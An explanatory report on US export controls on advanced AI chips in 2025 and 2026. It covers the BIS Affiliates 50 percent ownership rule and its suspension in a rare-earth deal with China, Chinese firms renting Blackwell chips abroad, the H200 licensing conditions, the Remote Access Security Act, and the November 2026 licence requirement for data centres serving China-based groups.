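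The foreign direct product rules also extend to companies owned by listed parties. If Huawei owned 15 percent of a company and another listed party owned 35 percent, a Taiwanese factory could need a US licence to sell that company a chip, because of Huawei's footnote 1 designation. The factory would have to research its customer's shareholders as well as the customer itself.

### The duty to find out

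BIS applies this rule on a *strict liability* basis, so a seller that supplies a restricted subsidiary without a licence violates it even without knowing who owns the company. The seller's knowledge affects only the penalty. The headquarters test, by contrast, applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of where the buyer or its parent is based.

BIS therefore told sellers that they had a duty to learn who owned the other parties to a deal. It also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, which applies when a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner. The seller must then find out how large the owner's stake is. If it cannot, it must apply for whatever licence the listed owner would need, unless a licence exception is available.

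The application must name the listed owners and explain how the seller tried to establish their share of the customer. If BIS finds that they own less than half, it returns the application and says that no licence is needed. A customer has a reason to show the seller its ownership records, because leaving the share unknown has much the same effect as admitting to 50 percent ownership. Red Flag 29 is less useful if the customer has hidden its listed owner completely, because the seller would have no warning but would still be liable.

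### Adding up the stakes

The first two rows of this table follow an example in the rule, in which companies A and B are both on the Entity List. The other rows extend the example. Unlisted investors own the remaining shares.

| Company | Owners that matter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A owns 35 percent, B owns 15 percent | 35 + 15 = 50 | Restricted |
| D | C owns 50 percent | C is restricted, so its whole stake counts | Restricted |
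| E | D owns 50 percent | D is restricted, so its whole stake counts | Restricted |
| F | A owns 34 percent, B owns 15 percent | 34 + 15 = 49 | Not restricted, but a warning sign |
| G | F owns 100 percent | F is not restricted, and A and B indirectly hold only 49 percent | Not restricted, but a warning sign |

If BIS multiplied the stakes at each level, A and B together would hold only 25 percent of D (0.5 × 0.5) and 12.5 percent of E (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and neither D nor E would be restricted. Instead, the rule restricts E, in which A and B have an eighth of the economic interest, but not F, in which they have almost half. This makes sense if the aim is to identify companies that listed parties can direct, since a half share at every level may be enough to control the company at the bottom. But it assumes that A and B would act together, which two unrelated companies might not do.

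BIS still treats a significant minority stake, such as 49 percent, as a red flag, and warns that it may later list companies with such owners by name. A seller dealing with F should make sure that the goods are not going on to A or B. If the seller is satisfied that they are not, and no other control applies, it can ship without a licence.

This gives listed companies an obvious way to avoid the rule. If A sold 1 percent of C to a friendly investor, C and all the companies below it would no longer be covered. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. But companies could avoid a 25 percent threshold in the same way, and sellers would have to investigate many more shareholders.

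### Relationships the rule does not cover

The ownership rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to its parent. If BIS lists one subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese group, the parent can still buy American goods for its own use. So can the listed company's sister companies, as long as listed parties own less than half of each. BIS advises caution with parent companies, but does not automatically require a licence.

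The rule also does not cover control without ownership. A listed company might choose another company's directors, provide most of its funding through loans or be its only customer. BIS names shared board members as a red flag, but influence without a 50 percent stake does not trigger the licence requirement.

American companies are exempt, whoever owns them, probably because ECRA allows BIS to list foreign persons and the Affiliates Rule extends those listings. Sales within the United States are also not normally exports. A listed Chinese company's Californian subsidiary can therefore buy chips from Nvidia like any other local customer, although it needs a licence to send them to its parent.

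Aivres, the Californian server maker that supplied Megaspeed, falls outside the rule for two reasons. It is American, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held only 33 percent of it. According to Asia Times, which cites that figure, Inspur Electronic Information still described Aivres as a wholly owned business, renamed from Inspur Systems, in its interim report of August 2023, five months after Inspur's listing. The company's next annual report, in April 2024, did not mention Aivres.

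These changes began well before BIS published the 50 percent threshold, so Inspur cannot have made them simply to get below it. But they show how quickly a company's name and reported ownership can change after a listing. Asia Times also cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks of that period and would not have restricted Aivres's purchases.

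There may be other companies like Aivres. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. BIS could send such a company an "is informed" letter requiring licences for its exports, but it would first have to notice the company. The Affiliates Rule was meant to solve that problem.

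### How many companies, and at what cost

The best-known estimates of the rule's reach come from firms that sell ownership data to exporters. WireScreen, which specialises in Chinese companies, searched its records for companies owned by about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. It found more than 20,000 subsidiaries and indirectly owned companies that met the 50 percent standard, or about 15 for each listed party.

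Before BIS adopted the rule, Kharon ran a similar analysis of all 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. It found thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, almost none of which had ever appeared on a government list. Both firms benefit when exporters think ownership is hard to trace, and another database might produce a different total. Even so, tens of thousands is plausible for China alone, since Inspur directly held shares in about 30 companies.

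BIS expected the rule to bring in only 245 more licence applications a year, or about one for every 80 Chinese companies affected by WireScreen's count. Many of these companies probably buy nothing that is subject to the EAR, and many sellers would drop a restricted customer instead of applying for a licence they expected BIS to refuse. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

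Sellers would do most of the extra work because, as BIS acknowledged, the government's combined screening list would no longer include every restricted company. A seller can ask a customer for its share register, but the customer may not know who owns its shareholders, and public records in some countries do not show the real owner.

The burden also extends beyond American exporters. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* notes that goods subject to the EAR usually remain so when resold in any country. A small distributor in Singapore would need to investigate a Malaysian customer's owners before reselling an American server, even if it had no compliance staff.

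BIS issued a temporary general licence, intended to last about two months, that permitted sales to affected companies in allied countries and to most joint ventures with American or allied partners. Companies could also ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption, which required a unanimous vote. BIS expected 35 such requests a year.

On balance, the Inspur case is a strong argument for the rule. Officials knew within days that Inspur had subsidiaries missing from the Entity List, and one of them was a large public company, yet BIS took two years to add it. BIS would take even longer to find a private company that Inspur had set up last month, but an ownership rule covers such a company from its first day.

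Listing companies individually still spares sellers from researching ownership and lets BIS adapt the restrictions to each company. For example, it gave Inspur's six subsidiaries a footnote 4 designation, which covers many foreign-made items, and a "policy of denial" for licence applications. The two methods work best together, with BIS publishing the names of affiliates it finds and the ownership rule covering the rest. BIS said it might do this.

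The rule would have changed less for the most powerful AI chips than these figures suggest. The headquarters test already required a licence to send H100s to Inspur's foreign subsidiaries, because their ultimate parent was in China. The Affiliates Rule mattered more for goods below the AI thresholds, such as ordinary processors, network equipment and parts for chip factories.

### The bargain with China

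In April 2025, China introduced export controls on some rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products. It greatly widened the controls on 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. The timing suggests that China was responding to the rule, although China and the United States were also in dispute over tariffs.

President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return.

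According to ArentFox Schiff, the Treasury Secretary first announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October, and the White House then published a fact sheet. BIS's formal suspension took effect on 10 November, so exporters had to follow the rule for eleven days after learning that the government was about to suspend it.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the 50 percent rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 5 November 2026, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treated the extension as part of the trade truce.

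China's next steps support that reading:

| Announced | Chinese control | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2026 | Controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | A ban in principle on sending the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with military uses, and stricter checks on graphite | 27 January 2027 |

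AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the first extension as preserving part of the 2025 deal. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) says the two governments were negotiating a broader agreement. The details of the second extension come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

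### A security rule as a term of trade

In September 2025 BIS wrote that the "legally distinct" standard was not enough to protect US national security. Six weeks later it restored that standard without arguing that the danger had passed, saying only that it would keep evaluating US interests during the suspension. BIS did not consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule before suspending it or extending the suspension, so the objections about cost and opaque records do not explain either decision.

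The bargain may still have been reasonable. A shortage of rare earths could stop production at American factories, and if the alternative was a long interruption in supply, losing the ownership rule for a year probably did less harm. BIS kept the Entity List and could still name subsidiaries one by one, as it did in November 2026 when it listed Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five other companies.

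But the suspension makes the rule less effective even if it returns. Listed companies will have had 14 months to reduce their stakes below 50 percent or move purchases to companies the rule does not cover. China also has evidence that restricting minerals can win relief from US technology controls. Before issuing a broad new rule, BIS may now have to consider what China could withhold in response and whether the White House would keep the rule in place.

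### What exporters must check in the meantime

Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the "legally distinct" standard applies again during the suspension. A Malaysian company half owned by Inspur can therefore buy an ordinary American server without a licence, if BIS has not listed the company itself and no other control applies. The seller must still check whether a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end-user, because a subsidiary may be buying on its parent's behalf.

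Several other controls still require research into ownership. Sellers of AI chips must apply the headquarters test, and Americans must apply the Treasury's 50 percent rule to blocked persons. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's rule on remote access has also required chip exporters to check whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau own or control their customers. A company that sells AI chips must therefore do much of the same research whether or not the Affiliates Rule returns, while a company that sells ordinary processors could do far less without the rule.

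The two-month extension makes planning difficult because BIS can take up to 90 days to decide on a licence. A seller that has agreed to deliver servers in February 2027 to a subsidiary the rule would restrict may not have time to get a licence after learning that the rule is coming back. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) advised companies to use the suspension to reduce their exposure and fill gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners. A seller could also reserve the right to cancel the order if the rule returns.

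While the Affiliates Rule was in force, BIS could learn from licence applications which listed parties owned a buyer, how large their stakes were and how the seller had found out. It could not routinely see sales to companies in which listed parties held less than half, chips that American companies with listed owners bought inside the United States, or computing power that listed companies rented.

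## Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and the first attempts to control it, 2023 to mid-2026

From November 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips through a foreign subsidiary, and BIS would probably refuse it. The company could still rent them, because the EAR did not usually restrict who used chips over the internet if their owner had no Chinese parent and kept them outside China.

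BIS first wrote a licence requirement aimed at such rentals in November 2026. Before then the government made three narrower attempts to identify remote users or restrict some of them, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clearer powers.

### How a rental works

Suppose an AI developer in Beijing wants to train a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

1. A Malaysian-owned company orders the servers from an American server maker. Before 19 November 2026 the seller ordinarily needed no licence.
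2. The Malaysian company installs the servers in Malaysia and keeps them there.
3. The Beijing developer signs a contract for the use of the servers, perhaps for several years. BIS had treated such rentals as a service, not an export, since 2009.
4. The developer sends its training data to Malaysia, trains the model, and copies the finished weights back to China.

The Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some closed models under US export controls if developers trained them on American chips, but BIS never enforced it. According to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the limits on sharing controlled technology and on American support for certain activities still applied. A commercial developer training an ordinary language model could usually avoid both limits.

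The Wall Street Journal described one such job in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried 60 hard drives in their luggage, with about 4.8 petabytes of training data in total. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken more than a year.

### Three reported deals

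Newspapers have described several larger arrangements, and the table lists three. The Wall Street Journal reported the first in November 2025 and the third in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported the second in December 2025.

| Chinese customer | Company providing the chips | Location | Reported number of Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company | Jakarta | About 2,300 |
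| Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat | Datasection, a Japanese data centre company | Osaka | Most of about 15,000 |
| ByteDance, which founded TikTok | Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian cloud company | Malaysia | About 36,000 |

The chips for INF Tech came in 32 server racks, which Indosat bought for about $100 million from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. INF Tech said it did no military research. Tencent's contract went through a third party and was worth more than $1.2 billion. The ByteDance figure comes from a plan, so it is weaker evidence of how many chips the company was using.

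None of these customers would probably have got a licence to buy the same chips for a data centre in China. Measured by TPP, one B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the three arrangements together are equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s. That is close to the CNAS median estimate of the total number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

The total is probably much larger. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. By its calculation, that would raise China's total advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent in 2026. These figures imply that China would have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s without renting, and that rented chips would make up nearly two-fifths of the new total.

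This is a rough estimate. The three deals in the table account for less than a fifth of it, the parties may not carry out every contract that newspapers report, and nobody has an exact count of the chips in China. But even if the true figure were half as large, renting would matter more than smuggling.

### Is renting safer than selling?

Nvidia says the export rules deliberately allow companies to build and run data centres outside China. Nvidia and some analysts see an advantage in renting, because a chip in Osaka stays under Japanese law. China's government cannot seize it, and the owner can end the customer's access at any time. American companies also keep the business, which might otherwise go to Chinese chipmakers.

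Members of Congress from both parties reject this. They argue that the controls exist to deny Chinese developers computing power, and that a rented chip supplies as much of it as a bought one. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said in January 2026 that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The debate is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

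The ability to cut off a customer is most useful when the customer needs the chips every day, for example to run a chatbot, and much less useful when the customer is training a model. If ByteDance used 36,000 B200s at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, in about five weeks. Once ByteDance had copied the finished model to China, ending the rental would not take it back. BIS works slowly compared with a five-week training run. It took 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to put the company on the Entity List.

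Someone must also have a reason to cut the customer off. The data centre's owner wants the rent, and before November 2026 BIS usually had no licence conditions to enforce against the owner. BIS could threaten the owner's future supply of chips, which gave it real leverage over a growing company, but it first had to learn who the customers were.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track processors for audits by the US government. This should help show whether a chip is still in Osaka, but not who is renting it.

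The argument for renting is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's wish to sell chips to China. If the advantage of renting is that the chips stay out of China's reach, selling H200s to companies in Shanghai loses that advantage.

### The plan to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department first tried to deal with rentals on 29 January 2024, when it published a proposal for American companies that provide infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out computing hardware over a network. These companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and record details such as their addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

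A second part would have required American providers to report to Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce would also have been able to restrict particular customers or countries.

The proposal relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks rather than export control law, so Commerce did not have to argue that renting a chip is an export. Banks already collect much the same information about their customers, though a cloud company may open accounts in minutes for people it never meets.

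The proposal's main weakness was that it covered only American providers and their resellers. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani are foreign companies using chips they control themselves, so it would not have covered their deals. It might have moved business towards such companies, since Chinese customers could rent from them to avoid the checks.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks came from an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with that part.

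In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced a milder version in Congress, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse. A provider that suspected its largest customer would have a financial reason not to report it.

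### The statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a statement about the use of chips to train AI models. The statement explained how existing end-use controls, which Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* calls "catch-all controls", could apply to a data centre outside China, but it did not create a new control.

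BIS described three situations in which someone might need a licence:

- A supplier sends chips to a foreign cloud company, knowing that the company will train a model for a group based in a D:5 country or Macau.
- A cloud company that already has the chips starts using them for such a group.
- An American helps such a group train a model, even without supplying any chips.

In each case, a licence was required only if the person also knew that the model would serve a weapon of mass destruction or a military intelligence organisation. A supplier who knew only that ByteDance would train a commercial model on the chips did not need a licence under these rules.

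The statement was still useful to BIS. After May 2025, an American supplier could not easily claim not to know that training a model for Chinese military intelligence might need a licence. The statement applied to a Malaysian data centre as well as its American supplier, because a change in how the chips are used can be an in-country transfer.

But customers rarely announce such plans. INF Tech's stated interests were in finance and science, and a general-purpose model used by a bank can later be used by an intelligence service. The statement strengthened BIS's case once a military project had been discovered, but it gave BIS no regular way to find one, because it placed no general duty on data centres to tell BIS about their Chinese customers.

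### From the H20 to the H200

While Chinese companies rented Blackwell chips abroad, the US government was changing which chips they could buy at home. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the October 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, or to any company based there. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, neither of which the 2023 thresholds limited.

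The public learned of this from Nvidia's notice to investors, because BIS had not published a rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The ban on sales lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

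On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 percent. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power, measured by TPP. BIS carried out the decision in its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review.

In eight months, the government went from blocking the H20 to considering sales of a chip that the 2023 rule had effectively barred. The revenue shares Trump announced suggest that trade policy and income played a part alongside security. BIS said only that it was acting to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

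### The conditions for selling an H200

BIS limited case-by-case review to chips that fell below two thresholds and were on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

| | Limit | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | About 20,900 | About 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Case-by-case review? | Must be below both | Yes | Yes | No |

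The second threshold covers the memory speed that made the H20 good at running trained models.

An applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and must show that those sales will not use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips. These conditions protect American buyers more than they limit China, and would be hard to meet in a year when customers everywhere are short of chips.

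The volume limit is more direct. For each model of chip, the total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China:

500,000 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 billion TPP

That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years without a special agreement. The limit is half of US sales, so it grows as Americans buy more H200s. But Nvidia could not use this route for a chip made only for China, because the chip would have no US sales and its limit would be zero.

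Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a representative sample instead of every chip. The testing guards against a seller shipping a faster chip than BIS approved, but it does not stop a Chinese buyer from passing the chips on.

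The testing requirement also routes chips made in Taiwan through the United States on their way to China. Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips on 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, which gave the government a way to collect its share. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from any country other than the United States.

### What BIS asked about remote users

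The January 2026 rule set stricter conditions on remote access than any earlier ordinary licence for AI chips. A seller must give BIS a list of the customers who intend to rent the chips, if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer in China must explain how it checks its customers and must keep out military users and companies on the Entity List, even if they only want to use the chips remotely.

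If the buyer rents out the chips, the conditions also cover models that customers train on them. The buyer and its customers may not pass a model's weights to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. They also may not let a restricted party use the model over the internet, which a company with a popular public chatbot would probably struggle to ensure.

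BIS said it would routinely check the certifications but did not explain how. The seller depends on what the buyer in China tells it, and American officials have long struggled to inspect buyers there.

The rule applied these conditions only to chips going to China or Macau, which had an odd result for a Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s in early 2026.

| Arrangement | BIS's policy | Does BIS get a list of Chinese remote users? |
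|---|---|---|
| It buys the chips for a data centre in Shanghai | Case-by-case review | Yes |
| Its subsidiary buys them for a data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | No, because BIS would expect to refuse |
| It rents them from a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Ordinarily no licence | No |

BIS thus treated a Chinese company's purchase more favourably if the chips went to China than if they stayed in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily. BIS gave no reason for this in the rule. It also collected the names of remote users of H200s in Shanghai, but no such list covered the Chinese companies renting the more powerful Blackwell chips in Osaka and Jakarta.

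By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal, and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The list of remote users was a good idea, but BIS tied it to the H200 sales, which soon ended.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives took a more direct approach on 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by 51 to 0. An earlier version reached the Senate in 2024 but stalled there.

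Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill but blamed Trump for the lack of safeguards, because his administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, "remote access" has four main elements:

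1. A foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction.
2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The Commerce Secretary determines that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so a data centre operator might face a civil penalty if it carelessly failed to notice who its customer was. The bill does not lower the standard of proof for a crime.

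The Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under ECRA, but would not itself ban any rental. BIS would then have to write the rules, and until it did, Chinese companies could go on renting chips. BIS would have to keep two committees of Congress informed about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

Even the power to regulate would be a large change for cloud companies. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, they have built their compliance work on nearly twenty years of not treating computing power as an export. Baker McKenzie adds that BIS could enforce any new restrictions against foreign companies as well as American ones.

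### How the Senate text differs

Senators Dave McCormick (R-Pennsylvania) and Ron Wyden (D-Oregon) had introduced a bill with the same name in December 2025. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives BIS a much narrower power.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Only IaaS |
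| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Time limit | None | The power ends after ten years |

The House and Senate texts could both cover a Beijing company renting bare servers in Malaysia. Only the House text could cover a French company doing the same, or a customer of any nationality using a finished program on an American server. The Senate's test for companies resembles the headquarters test because it includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries.

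Some members of the House may have had the narrower bill in mind. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, told his colleagues that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase is in the Senate text, but the bill the House was about to vote on covered foreign persons from every country. The version Congress considered in 2024 had at least been limited to items on the Commerce Control List.

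The Senate text, by contrast, is too narrow in one respect. It covers IaaS, which means renting basic hardware, but a customer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company looks after the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions. IAPS warns that a company barred from IaaS could use a managed platform instead. It recommends adding managed platforms but keeping the limit to listed items, which seems sensible.

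The word "demonstrated" could also delay controls. The Senate text's examples of risks include training a model that makes it much easier to create biological weapons, finds and exploits software flaws automatically, or escapes human control. If BIS had to wait until remote use of an item had shown such a risk, it might gain the power to act only after the model had been trained. A court might accept evidence from similar models trained elsewhere, but the text does not settle this.

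BIS lacked clear authority over the rental of chips itself, which matters most for chips that have already arrived abroad. Senator Dave McCormick slightly overstated this gap when he argued for the Remote Access Security Act. In a statement from his office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), he said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when hostile users trained models on American chips remotely. BIS had claimed such authority in May 2025 for cases involving military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and in November 2026 it used its power over chip shipments to cover many commercial rentals too.

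IAPS notes that the House text also appears to cover software used over the internet, and so could let BIS restrict access to an American chatbot. Commerce had relied on other powers in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign users of two Anthropic models. IAPS thinks Congress could include such services, but says it should be careful to set limits if it does. Limits seem wise, since the House text would let the government decide which foreigners could log in to almost any American program.

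### Into the defence bill

In June 2026 Lawler proposed adding the House text of the Act to the annual defence bill, because supporters did not want to wait for a separate Senate vote (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). At the end of July the Senate bill was still awaiting a vote, and Freshfields thought it might become law through the defence bill.

In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the act would continue the ban on sending the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before approving a licence for less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not help unauthorised parties get remote access. This requirement resembles the checks in the January 2026 rule,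 but BIS could not drop it by itself because it would be law.

China objected when lawmakers moved three export control measures into the defence bill that month (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

By 4 December, according to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act had expanded to include language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said the text would make Commerce impose a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips.

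If McGuire is right, the defence bill would go further than the Remote Access Security Act by requiring BIS to control chip rentals, rather than just allowing it to. The bill would also give a firmer legal basis to a licence requirement for remote access, which BIS has so far had to address through its controls on chip shipments.

When negotiators released the text of the final defence bill on 8 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on it, and the Remote Access Security Act was still not law.

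Under the January 2026 rule, BIS could use licence applications to learn which Chinese customers would remotely use H200s and similar chips installed in China. But it could not routinely see who rented chips from non-Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan, how much computing power they used, or what models they trained.

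## November 2026: licences for data centres that rent to groups based in China

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued its first licence requirement aimed at ordinary commercial rentals of AI chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to groups based in China. The rule also extends the licence requirement for AI chips to five more countries, tightens the checks on chip factories' customers, and removes the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

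The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the control on rentals "a logical extension of existing controls", since sellers already needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary. BIS said that models trained or run on these chips could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

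### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", as the EAR broadly defines it, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers the AI chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, related products with the ".z" code, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

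The table converts the threshold into chips, using Nvidia's speeds for 8-bit arithmetic without the gains from skipping zeros.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 |
| 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | 757.96 | 333.3 |
| Smallest number of chips above the threshold | 758 | 334 |
| The same in servers of eight chips | 95 | 42 |

A data centre that rented a hundred eight-chip H100 servers to a group in Beijing would provide about 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold. The large rentals that newspapers reported in 2025 and 2026 are far above it. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta provide about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold, if each is as fast as a B200. ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia would provide more than a hundred times the threshold.

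A customer just below the threshold can still adapt an existing model, train a small one or run a finished one for many users, but could not realistically train one of the largest models. At 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights started.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. Renting 1,500 H100s for a month exceeds it, while renting 750 for a year does not, although the longer rental provides six times as much computing.

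The threshold also applies to each data centre rather than each customer, so a Chinese group could stay below it by renting a little computing power from each of many operators. But Chinese companies would need almost 900 separate data centres to keep the 670,000 H100 equivalents in IAPS's brief below the threshold. They could not easily train one large model across so many sites, and connecting the sites might make them count as one. Splitting is more practical for running finished models, because each site can run them independently.

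### One cloud company with two sites and three customers

Suppose a Japanese cloud company has data centres in Osaka and Tokyo. It rents chips to three customers.

| Customer | Site | Chips | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer based in Beijing | Osaka | 400 H100s | 6,332,800 | Yes |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group | Tokyo | 200 B200s | 7,200,000 | Yes, because of its parent |
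| A German carmaker | Osaka | 2,000 H100s | 31,664,000 | No |

The first two customers together have 13,532,800 TPP. This puts the cloud company over the threshold if its Osaka and Tokyo sites are "linked". According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the sites are separate, Osaka provides 6.3 million TPP to a Chinese group and Tokyo provides 7.2 million, and neither reaches the threshold.

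Many cloud companies will have to add up their Chinese customers across several buildings, because they often link their sites so that a failure at one does not interrupt the service. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to these customers. The company in this example could also bring the total down to just under 12 million by taking 97 H100s away from the Beijing developer.

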